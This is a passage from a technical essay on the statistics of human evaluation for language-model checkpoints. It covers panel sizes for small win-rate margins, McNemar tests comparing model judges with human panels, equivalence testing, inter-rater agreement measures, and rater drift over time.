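Detecting a two-point difference between two checkpoints' win rates against a baseline takes about 13,100 judgements per checkpoint, or 26,300 in all. If raters' preferences are reasonably consistent, the better checkpoint would win about 52% of direct comparisons with the other, and the panel could detect that with 6,568 judgements, a quarter as many.

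If the true win rates of the second and third iterations were the 77% and 86% that GPT-4 found, separating them would take about 360 decisive judgements for each iteration, assuming independent samples. The panel of Yuan and colleagues used 50 instructions, so the order of these two iterations could easily have come out the other way.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints recovers part of the loss. If the baseline answers one prompt very well, both checkpoints will probably lose on it, and the effect largely cancels when the developers subtract one checkpoint's score from the other's. The required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed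 by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5. Those questions had right and wrong answers, and preferences probably correlate less because raters add noise. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the comparison through the baseline would take about 13,100 judgements in total, twice as many as a direct one.

Direct comparison is already paired, because the same rater reads both answers to the same prompt. It needs more judgements than the alternative only if the correlation exceeds 0.75, or if developers want to rank many checkpoints and would have to compare each with every other.

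Misreading the output of sample-size software can also lead to a panel about half the size it should be. Kotawala tried five common formulas and calculators on a comparison between accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation ρ of 0.3. The correct requirement at 80% power is 1,028 questions. Three of the five give 515 if the user multiplies the number for unpaired samples by 1 − ρ, because that number covers only one of the two groups.

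Accumulated gains are easier to detect when checkpoints are compared with a fixed, old baseline than when each is compared with its predecessor. If ten successive checkpoints each beat their predecessor 52% of the time, and the gains add up on the log-odds scale, the tenth would beat the starting point about 69% of the time. A panel could detect this accumulated gain with fewer than 80 judgements, while detecting the gain from each step would take thousands. However, comparing only the tenth checkpoint with the starting point would not show which of the ten steps had helped.

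### Margins between real models

To find out how often developers face small margins, Lee collected human verdicts from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. Lee kept 15 pairs of models from MT-Bench and the 34 pairs from Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes.

Most of these comparisons were easy. The median margin on Arena was 0.32, equivalent to an 82% win rate, and 26 judgements would detect it. But six of the 34 Arena pairs, or 18%, had a margin of 0.10 or less, and detecting the median margin among those six would take about 506 judgements. On MT-Bench, three of the 15 pairs were that close, and detecting their median margin would take about 1,878 judgements.

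These estimates are rough because they rest on very few pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the margin below which a tenth of MT-Bench pairs fall runs from 0.007 to 0.230, which by the formula means anywhere from 50 judgements to more than 50,000. The data still support the conclusion that margins too small for an ordinary panel to detect occur regularly. Lee also found margins of 0.10 or less in 14% of comparisons between generated images and 41% of comparisons between code-writing models. Successive checkpoints of one model probably resemble each other more than most of the models on Arena do, so small margins should be more common in self-improvement than in any of these collections.

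Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and using its margin to plan the full panel. In the example, a pilot of 50 finds a 56% win rate, and the formula gives a full panel of 731 judgements. But the pilot's 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be fewer than 70 judgements or many thousands. A pilot can show that a difference is huge, but for smaller differences, developers do better to decide what size of gain is worth detecting and plan the panel for that.

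Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. In Lee's main comparison, margins were slightly smaller on MT-Bench than on Arena, both at the median and among the closest pairs. In another comparison, with 50 votes drawn for each pair, the median result was 6.6 standard errors from a tie on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. The two analyses may have covered different sets of Arena pairs.

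Lee explains this by noting that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Part of that difference is probably an artefact of Arena having only one vote per prompt. A prompt's win rate is then always 0% or 100%, so all the randomness of individual votes counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, which average out some of that randomness.

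The general idea is still plausible, since a panel learns nothing from prompts that both models answer equally well. But leaving those prompts out changes what the win rate measures. If a checkpoint improved only at planning trips and every prompt asks for an itinerary, the panel will find a large gain that most users would never notice.

### Dividing judgements among kinds of prompt

Lee proves that concentrating judgements on certain kinds of prompt cannot be relied on to help when developers do not know beforehand where the difference lies, even if some kinds reveal more than others.

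Suppose that prompts of type *i* make up a share wᵢ of all prompts, that the checkpoint's margin on them is δᵢ, and that they receive Nᵢ of the *B* judgements available. A single judgement on type *i* provides about 2δᵢ² units of information, measured by how far a coin with that bias is from a fair one. The total is

2 Σ Nᵢδᵢ² = 2 Σ (Nᵢ/wᵢ) wᵢδᵢ².

In the worst case, the whole difference between the models is confined to the type with the smallest ratio Nᵢ/wᵢ, which has the fewest judgements relative to its share. The average of these ratios, weighted by the shares wᵢ, is always *B*, so the smallest ratio can be no larger than *B*. It equals *B* only if every type receives judgements in proportion to its share.

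The proof concerns the worst case, and Lee's measure does not quite match what a panel estimates. It squares the margins, so a gain on one type of prompt and an equal loss on another count as a difference even if the overall win rate is exactly 50%. A simpler argument supports the same advice for the overall win rate. The variance of a single verdict is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.21 at 30% or 70%, so all types of prompt are about equally noisy and there is no reason to give any type more than its share of the judgements.

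Reallocating judgements can help when the difference between models is concentrated in a few types. Lee tested a two-stage method that collects a few judgements on every type, then the rest on the types with the largest apparent margins. In replays of existing votes, it brought no average benefit on Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised mean power from 6.7% to 8.1%, but nearly all the benefit came from a few of the 15 pairs. Even when the method helps, developers could use the second stage to learn only whether the models differ on the selected types, not which model is better overall.

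### The machine-translation precedent

Machine translation researchers had to deal with small differences between systems years earlier. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems that Microsoft had collected over two years. A typical comparison used about 1,200 human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, far more than most panels for language models use today.

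Most comparisons still had too few ratings. For translation from English to German, they reliably reached significance only when the systems differed by at least 3.5 points, but the median difference was 0.7 points. The number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting the median difference would take about 25 times as many, or some 30,000 per comparison. Ratings of single translations are noisier than choices between two answers, so these numbers do not carry over directly to such choices. But detection was difficult because many of the systems were already good and each new version improved only slightly on the last, and that reason does carry over.

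### Testing the gap between judge and panel

Studies of self-rewarding training also need to test the difference between the win rate from the human panel and the win rate from the model judge. If both judged the same pairs, McNemar's test is the right one to use. It uses only the pairs on which they disagree.

Suppose that on 500 pairs without ties the judge prefers the checkpoint 62% of the time and the panel 54% of the time.

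| | Panel prefers checkpoint | Panel prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers checkpoint | 215 | 95 | 310 |
| Judge prefers baseline | 55 | 135 | 190 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

The 350 pairs on which they agree add equally to both win rates, so the gap comes entirely from the other 150. If the judge and the panel favoured the checkpoint equally often on average, these 150 pairs would split about evenly. They split 95 to 55, which gives

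z = (95 − 55) / √(95 + 55) ≈ 3.3.

This is well above 1.96, so the gap is significant. The panel's preference for the checkpoint is not significant, because 270 wins out of 500 give z = (270 − 250)/(√500/2) ≈ 1.8. The developers have good evidence that the judge overstated the gain, by somewhere between 3 and 13 points, but they do not yet have good evidence that there was a gain. They also cannot conclude that the whole gain was judge-relative, because the panel's result is compatible with a true win rate as high as 58%.

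When few pairs disagree, an exact calculation is better than the formula for *z*. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates the probability directly.

Pairing helps here too. If the judge and the panel had worked on separate samples of 500 pairs, the same win rates would have given a *z* of only 2.6. In planning, the requirement for a gap *g* is

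n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² (D − g²) / g²,

where *D* is the share of pairs on which the judge and the panel disagree. With disagreement on 30% of pairs, an eight-point gap takes about 480 pairs at 90% power, and a two-point gap takes nearly 7,900. A panel can thus expose a badly inflated judge long before it can measure a small improvement.

Raters who sometimes choose at random can contribute to a significant gap between the judge's win rate and the panel's. They pull the panel's win rate towards 50%, which makes the judge's look too high even if it is right. For random choices alone to turn a true 62% into 54%, raters would have to make them in two thirds of the pairs. That is implausible for a careful panel, but random choices in a tenth of the pairs would account for about one of the eight points.

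### Why a null result does not show equality

A non-significant result may mean that the models are equally good or that the panel was too small to detect a difference, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways of reducing bias in model judges on 400 pairs, rightly presents such results only as "no evidence of effect at n=400".

Ignoring the distinction has misled researchers before. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues found no significant difference between human and machine translations of Chinese news and concluded that the two were equally good, one of the first claims that machines had reached human parity. Wei and colleagues report that Toral and others later re-examined the claim with different evaluation methods and found significant differences. Because the change of method mattered, more ratings of the original kind might not have settled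 the question.

*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose developers used a model judge to mark answers as right or wrong, and checked its marks against the majority verdict of three human assessors. They ran 15 McNemar tests on 100 answers each, and only one was significant. They took the results for one set of systems to show that the judge was "statistically equivalent" to people.

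Ten of the 15 tests could not have found a significant difference, because the judge and the human assessors disagreed on five answers or fewer. With so few disagreements, even a completely one-sided split is not significant at the 5% level. Across all 15 tests, however, the judge was stricter than the assessors in 54 cases and more lenient in 15. The tests reused the same questions for different systems, so the cases are not fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such an uneven split. The developers did notice that the judge scored answers two or three points lower than people on average. That bias may be harmless for their purposes, but it is as large as the gains a late-stage panel is meant to detect.

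To show that two models are practically equal, developers have to decide in advance how large a difference would still be too small to matter, and claim equality only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with the limit set at 0.25 points. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models counted as equivalent. The interval also lay just above zero, so the small model may have been better, but by an amount too small to matter.

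This kind of proof is not cheap. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, showing with 90% power that it lies between 48% and 52% takes

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² / (4 × 0.02²) ≈ 6,800

decisive judgements, slightly more than detecting a win rate of 52%. The second 1.645 is larger than the 1.28 in the earlier formula because the result can now miss in either direction. A panel of 500 that finds a win rate of 50.5% has an interval from about 47% to 54%, and so cannot rule out a gain of three points.

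*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal performance. Singh calculates, for example, that a comparison of two compressed models on 1,000 mathematics problems would have needed 2,730 problems to establish equality within two points. That figure is too low, because the formula allows for a miss in only one direction and gives about 60% power instead of the intended 80%.

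In the same comparison, the two compressed models differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy, but nearly 18% of the problems had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An average win rate can also conceal such changes, so a panel may split 50 to 50 on a checkpoint that has become better at giving advice and worse at explaining. Win rates for each kind of prompt would show this if the changes were large, though each would rest on only part of the panel's judgements.

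### Why significant results from small panels exaggerate

A small panel can also mislead when it does find a significant gain. With 50 judgements, a checkpoint must win at least 33, or 66%, to reach significance. If its true win rate is 52%, it can reach that threshold only by luck, and any significant result will overestimate its win rate by at least 14 points, however carefully the raters worked.

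The table shows what happens at different panel sizes when the true win rate is 52%.

| Judgements | Chance of a significant win | Lowest significant win rate | Average win rate among significant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 66% | 68% |
| 500 | 14% | 54.4% | 55.5% |
| 2,000 | 43% | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| 6,568 | 90% | 51.2% | 52.1% |

At 500 judgements, a significant win overstates the margin almost threefold on average. At 50 judgements, it overstates the margin ninefold, and about one in five significant results wrongly favours the baseline. Wei and colleagues warn that routinely running underpowered comparisons can raise the share of errors among significant results. Testing many checkpoints and reporting only the wins makes the problem worse.

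A result that only just reaches significance deserves caution. Kotawala describes two models whose scores on 10,042 questions differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 under one version of the test and 0.054 under another. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. Even if the true difference were exactly 0.46 points, repeating the test with new questions would reach significance only about half the time.

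After a surprising win, developers can get an unbiased estimate by running a second panel on fresh prompts. Luck probably contributed to the first result, since they followed it up because it was high. The second result avoids this bias as long as they report it whether it is high or low.

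## Agreement between raters

The sample-size formula treats every verdict as correct, but two people who read the same pair of answers often prefer different ones. This disagreement can multiply the number of judgements a panel needs, by a factor that depends on why the raters disagree.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It includes agreement by luck, since two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's *kappa* removes the luck:

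κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where *A* is raw agreement and *C* is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out the same overall shares of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, and the checkpoint is much better than the baseline.

| | Rater 2 prefers checkpoint | Rater 2 prefers baseline | Total |
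|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers checkpoint | 84 | 7 | 91 |
| Rater 1 prefers baseline | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 2 = 86 pairs, so A = 0.86. Each prefers the checkpoint 91% of the time, so C = 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836, and

κ = (0.86 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.15.

Two raters who picked the checkpoint 91% of the time without reading anything would agree on almost 84 pairs, so agreeing on 86 is barely an improvement. The low kappa means that the raters hardly agree about which prompts the checkpoint does worse on, but it is no reason to doubt that the checkpoint is better overall.

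Kappa also depends on how the analyst records the verdicts. If the computer assigns sides at random and the analyst writes "left" or "right" instead of "checkpoint" or "baseline", each rater picks the left answer about half the time. *C* then falls to 0.5, and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.72.

Raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa when one label is much more common than the others. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) asked language models for Persian equivalents of English idioms, and two native speakers labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or invented. The raters agreed on 95.9% of the idioms from Qwen3-235B and 90.2% of those from GPT-4.1, but kappa was lower for Qwen3 (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.80). About 94% of Qwen3's idioms were invented, so two raters who each used that label at the same rate, but at random, would have agreed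 on almost 90% of them.

Krippendorff's *alpha* applies the same correction to disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the items. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing verdicts, and can count a near miss as less than a full disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on only 55.8% of the answers, but alpha was 0.69, because raters who disagreed often gave adjacent scores.

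Two raters choosing between two answers either agree completely or disagree completely. If the analyst records verdicts by side and each side wins about half of them, kappa and alpha are both close to 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement rate.

### Mistakes and tastes

Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a medicine. One rater knows the right dose, and the other mistakenly prefers the wrong answer because it reads better. If both answers give the right dose, the raters may still disagree without either being mistaken, because one wants a short reply and the other wants an explanation.

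Much of the disagreement on everyday requests seems to be of the second kind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted conflicting verdicts by cause. Raters differed over how long an answer should be, how to organise it, which piece of creative writing they liked, and whether and how a model should refuse a request.

Experts also differ in which qualities they value most. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank research reports written by AI systems and, in some rounds, rate particular qualities of each report. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Two such experts can rank a pair of reports differently even if they agree about every strength and weakness of both.

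Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake or because their tastes differ, and only mistakes are noise around a true answer. If 54% of readers would prefer the checkpoint, the preferences of the other 46% are part of the result, not errors that conceal a higher figure. Hosseini and colleagues used a third rater to settle disputed labels, which makes sense when an idiom either exists or doesn't, but on a matter of taste a third rater only adds another preference.

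### The cost of mistakes

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each rater picks the worse one with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

If the checkpoint has the better answer in a share 0.5 + δ of the pairs, a rater prefers it with probability

(0.5 + δ)(1 − e) + (0.5 − δ)e = 0.5 + δ(1 − 2e).

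The observed margin is therefore δ(1 − 2e), or

observed margin = δ√(2A − 1).

The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so mistakes multiply it by 1/(2A − 1).

| Raw agreement | Mistakes per rater | Judgements multiplied by | A true 62% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 | 60.7% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 | 59.3% |
| 71% | 18% | 2.4 | 57.8% |
| 60% | 28% | 5 | 55.4% |
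| 55% | 34% | 10 | 53.8% |

Expert graders in OpenAI's GDPval agreed 71% of the time, which is respectable for difficult work. But if mistakes caused all the disagreement, a panel with that level of agreement would need about 15,600 decisive judgements to detect a true win rate of 52%, compared with 6,568 for a panel that made no mistakes.

The panel probably needs more judgements than this, because raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In an extreme case, they never err on 42% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Raw agreement is again 71%, but if the checkpoint does equally well on both kinds of pair, its measured margin shrinks to 42% of the true one, instead of the 65% when errors are equally likely on every pair. The panel then needs 5.7 times as many judgements as it would if raters never erred.

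When raters make the same mistake, their measured agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. For example, a confident tone may mislead both raters into the same wrong judgment.

### How mistakes can make a good judge look bad

The same shrinkage affects the comparison between the panel and the model judge. In the earlier example of 500 pairs, the judge preferred the checkpoint 62% of the time and the panel 54%, a gap of eight points with a range of roughly 3 to 13.

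If the judge was right every time and the raters agreed with one another on 71% of the pairs, the raters' mistakes alone would lower the panel's win rate to about 58%, four points below the judge's. Four points is within the range of 3 to 13, so the developers can't conclude that the judge overstated the gain.

Developers can correct for this by dividing the panel's margin by √(2A − 1), which raises the panel's 54% to about 56%. But the correction enlarges the sampling error by the same factor, and it needs a good estimate of *A*. If two raters judge the same 200 pairs and agree on 71%, the true agreement could easily be between 65% and 77%, so the multiplier for the number of judgements could be between 1.8 and 3.4.

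Applying the correction to differences in taste would also be wrong. If the raters disagreed because they like different things, 54% is the panel's best estimate of how often people prefer the checkpoint, and the judge's 62% is too high.

Independent mistakes cannot move a win rate from one side of 50% to the other, so they do not explain a case in which the judge prefers the checkpoint and a panel significantly prefers the baseline.

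### Agreement between similar systems

Agreement depends on the answers being compared as well as on the raters. For Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, three raters judged each comparison on a set of more than 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured by the chance-corrected statistic Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was towards the lower end when the models were about equally good, like the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and towards the upper end when one was clearly better.

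In a March 2026 study, Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports from six systems, three at a time, with two experts ranking each set. The two experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the systems that ranked first and last overall, but on only 55.3% of those between the top two. The model judge's agreement with the experts fell more steeply, from 83.7% to 43.4%. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that models' scores track human ratings less well when people rate the answers as similar in quality.

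The drop in agreement between the experts is uncertain. If the study spread its 600 comparisons evenly over the 15 possible pairs of systems, each figure rests on about 40 comparisons, and an 18-point difference could be due to chance. Agreement on the two best systems was also no lower than the 55.0% average over all six. Because the experts could declare a tie, chance agreement was below 50%, and the table of multipliers does not apply to these figures.

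Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other did not. They report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit for every disagreement would add only 22.5 points, so they must have used a more generous rule to get the higher figure. Either way, many of the disagreements were between an expert with a slight preference and one with none.

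Agreement was lower still in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), a study of short stories. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. Each pair had one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a counterpart without that training, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The readers chose the better story on five qualities and overall, and could not declare a tie. Averaged over all six questions, raw agreement was 53.9% and alpha was 0.07. On overall preference, raw agreement was 51.9% and alpha was 0.04, barely better than chance.

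An earlier study had readers judge the same five qualities in stories by people and by older, often weaker models. The average of five readers' scores had a reliability of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means that the average reflects only real differences between stories. The researchers estimate a reliability of 0.27 for five readers in the new study. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier readers scored stories instead of choosing between two, but one would expect lower reliability when the stories are more alike.

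The researchers conclude that the readers disagreed because their tastes differed, not because they were careless. Some of their evidence is weak. All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 pairs, which is not far above the one or so expected if they had all chosen by coin toss. Most readers' overall choices also matched their choices on at least one of the five qualities, but a reader who picked a favourite at a glance and then rated it better on all five would show the same pattern.

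The differences between individual readers are better evidence that at least some of them wanted different things from a story. One reader preferred the reasoning model in 37% of the pairs and another in 80%. If all seven had made random mistakes equally often about the same pairs, their rates would rarely have been more than 13 points from the 55% average.

When readers agree this rarely, the size of the gap between their preferences and the model judge's is very weak evidence on its own of whether the judge is wrong. The judge in the study scored the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of the pairs, while readers preferred it in 55%. If mistakes had caused all the disagreement between readers, their 51.9% agreement rate would turn a true 98% preference into about 59%, close to the study's result. The spread between readers counts against this explanation, as do the DeepSeek stories,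 where the judge favoured the reasoning model 95% of the time and the readers leaned the other way.

Successive checkpoints of one model are likely to be at least as similar as these systems, so a panel may have to detect a smaller margin with raters who agree less often. If the true win rate is 52% and raters' mistakes limit their agreement to 60%, the panel would need about 33,000 decisive judgements.

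However, better answers do not always lower agreement. Raw agreement was lower for GPT-4.1 than for Qwen3, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that stronger models produce more borderline cases. But kappa was higher for GPT-4.1, so much of the difference in raw agreement probably arose because raters could use the same label more often for Qwen3.

Developers can partly predict where raters will disagree by checking where model judges disagree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had four people compare corrected versions of sentences. They reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where three model judges had been unanimous, and on 38% of the pairs where the models had split. Leaving out the pairs that split the models would raise agreement, but it would also remove many of the close cases that a late-stage panel is supposed to decide.

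### One rater per prompt or several

Giving each pair to three raters and taking the majority verdict can reduce mistakes. If raters make mistakes independently at rate *e*, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. At 71% agreement, that lowers the rate of mistakes from 18% to 8%. The table shows the effect on a panel that has to detect a true win rate of 52%.

| | Prompts | Judgements |
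|---|---|---|
| Raters who never err | 6,568 | 6,568 |
| One rater per prompt | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Majority of three raters | 9,400 | 28,200 |

The majority vote needs 40% fewer prompts but 1.8 times as many judgements. It is useful when good prompts are scarce, but showing each rater a new prompt is better when raters' time is the main expense.

The general rule uses the *design effect*, the factor by which repeated ratings raise the number of judgements needed. For *m* ratings of each prompt, it is

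1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same prompt. When the verdicts split about evenly, ρ is 2A − 1. At 71% agreement, ρ is 0.42, and averaging three ratings per prompt takes 1.84 times as many judgements as single ratings, almost the same as the majority vote. However many people judge one prompt, their verdicts together are worth no more than 1/ρ, or about 2.4, verdicts on separate prompts.

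When readers barely agree, a second vote on the same pair is almost as informative as a vote on a new pair. In the story study, the correlation between votes on the same pair was only 0.03, so seven votes per pair gave a design effect of 1.18, and the 420 votes on overall preference were about as informative as 356 votes on separate pairs.

Correlation between one rater's own verdicts was a much bigger problem in that study. Under one setting, readers preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives a 95% interval from about 52% to 68%, which looks like a clear win for GPT-5. An analysis that allows for differences between readers and between pairs gives 43% to 78%, about as wide as the interval from 30 independent votes. Having the same seven people read more stories would have helped only a little, because the result depended so heavily on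 who they were. If 70 readers had judged two pairs each, the same number of votes could have generalised much better to other readers.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this problem. They simulated panels using toxicity ratings of social media comments, in which the same raters had judged batches of 20 comments. The task was to tell a model that matched human ratings from one with 30% of its ratings altered at random. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to reach significance on most of the eight measures they tried. When it kept the batches together, four of those measures needed 2,500 ratings and three needed 1,000. They tried only a few panel sizes, so the fivefold increase is approximate, but ignoring the batches clearly made the evidence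 look stronger than it was.

The same study recommends collecting more ratings per item because several of its measures compare a model with the whole spread of human opinion on each item, which a single rating can't show. The advice to use one rater per prompt applies to win rates, which are averages over prompts and raters and can be estimated well from single ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to test explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, found the lowest error at most budgets with one or two raters per input.

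Some prompts need more than one rater, because developers can't measure agreement from single ratings. A reasonable compromise is to give most prompts to one rater each, spread the work over many raters, and have a second rater judge a random few hundred prompts. To distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, developers can also ask a rater to judge the same pair again later, since a stable taste should produce the same verdict.

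### Instructions that raise agreement

When agreement is low, developers often write more detailed instructions. These help when raters disagree because they overlooked something. For example, telling raters to check every calculation will reduce mistakes, so agreement rises and the verdicts become more accurate.

An instruction about taste can raise agreement just as much without making the verdicts more accurate. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a detailed answer and 40% a short one. Two randomly chosen readers then agree 52% of the time. If the instructions tell every rater to prefer the short answer, agreement may approach 100%, but it then reflects how well the raters follow the rule, and the panel picks the answer that most readers like less.

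A milder version of this may have affected the panel in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026). Five raters compared each model's reply with one a professional writer had written for the same conversation. The instructions told them to give the model's reply at most 3 points out of 5 for content if it was wordier or more detailed than the writer's, even if it contained everything in the writer's. GPT-4o scored below its predecessor GPT-3.5, which surprised the researchers, who then found that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging. The raters may well have disliked that, but the instructions would have lowered its content scores even if they hadn't.

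The study also shows that a question raters easily agree on can fail to distinguish between models. Subasic and colleagues considered asking raters which of two replies was the more reasonable continuation. In a pilot, raters struggled to rank two reasonable replies, and the researchers concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and lower agreement. They instead asked whether a single reply was reasonable, yes or no. Every model except a control that gave random replies scored well above 80%, and the differences between models were small. The researchers sensibly treat the question as a basic check, but it would be nearly useless for a panel that has to compare two good checkpoints.

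Narrower questions can raise agreement because raters don't have to weigh one quality against another. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, when experts ranked reports by overall preference, their choices matched the model judge's coverage scores only 25.0% of the time. When they rated coverage itself, the match was 58.3%. These figures come from only 20 questions. Narrower questions also do not always help. In the story study, readers agreed on empathy 59% of the time but on narrative complexity only 52%, about the same as on overall preference.

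Developers can test the effect of an instruction by giving it to a random half of the raters and including some pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. If the instructed raters catch more of these errors than the other raters do, the instruction has made their verdicts more accurate. If they catch no more errors, but agree with each other more often on the remaining pairs and prefer different answers than the other raters do, the instruction has probably replaced their preferences with the developers'. That is acceptable if the developers want to know whether the checkpoint follows their style guide, but the win rate no longer measures which answers people would choose for themselves.

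## Drift in raters' standards over time

*Rater drift* is a change over time in the standards that raters apply. A panel might prefer a checkpoint to its baseline in 58% of comparisons in January and 52% in June, even if it reads the same answers both times. Either drift or chance can produce such a change. Drift is mainly a problem for developers who follow a model through months of training and run the panel in *waves*, which are runs on separate occasions.

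In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons (74% if their first preference had been strong, 59% if it had been slight). Changed verdicts like these indicate drift only if more of them move one way than the other. If as many changes favour the checkpoint as the baseline, the win rate stays the same and the rater is merely inconsistent.

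### Within a session

Practice and fatigue can change a rater's accuracy within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved over the first few images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and then declined. Other people labelled the same images accurately, so harder images do not explain the drops. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, easy questions meant to catch people who have stopped reading.

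Drops this large affected fewer than 1% of the workers, but sorting photographs takes less effort than reading two long answers. Specialists tire too. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 71.7% late in the morning.

When raters get tired and choose more carelessly, the measured win rate moves towards 50%. By the earlier formula for mistakes, a true win rate of 60% appears as 59% if raters err on 5% of pairs and as 57% if they err on 15%. If developers show all of one checkpoint's pairs before another's, the effect of tiredness can look like a difference between the checkpoints. Showing the pairs in random order spreads the tiredness evenly over both.

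### Between waves

Months of reading AI answers can also change what a rater notices. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than", which many readers now associate with AI writing. The phrase is seven times as common in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of it without knowing where each came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them.

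| Share of uses from 2026 papers marked annoying | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| Second annotator | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The first annotator reported that the work had made them more discerning, which is consistent with the rise in the later set. The second annotator's rate nearly doubled between the first two batches, which they labelled on different days, but was flat within each. Chance could explain part of this, since a test for a trend over the whole sequence gave a p-value of 0.07. The two annotators' rates later moved in opposite directions, so assuming that everyone becomes stricter with experience would not have corrected for the drift.

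The researchers had also hidden 80 repeated items among each annotator's work. The annotators gave the same label again to 76% and 84% of them, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". Each repeat appeared in the same batch as the original, so this check could not have detected a jump between batches. To detect that kind of drift, a panel has to repeat items from one wave to the next.

Raters' standards can also depend on what other examples they see. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 examples in the second batch because people may apply a category more or less readily when it becomes rarer. Similarly, as models improve and serious errors become rare, a panel's raters may start to mark down small faults that they used to ignore.

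Over longer gaps, even an expert may not reproduce their own judgements. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the work twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert placed the boundaries in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but agreed much less with their own earlier labels (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity was not the cause. The study covers one reader and an unusually interpretive task, but it suggests that raters' judgements of which answer is more insightful will drift more over time than their judgements of which answer contains an error.

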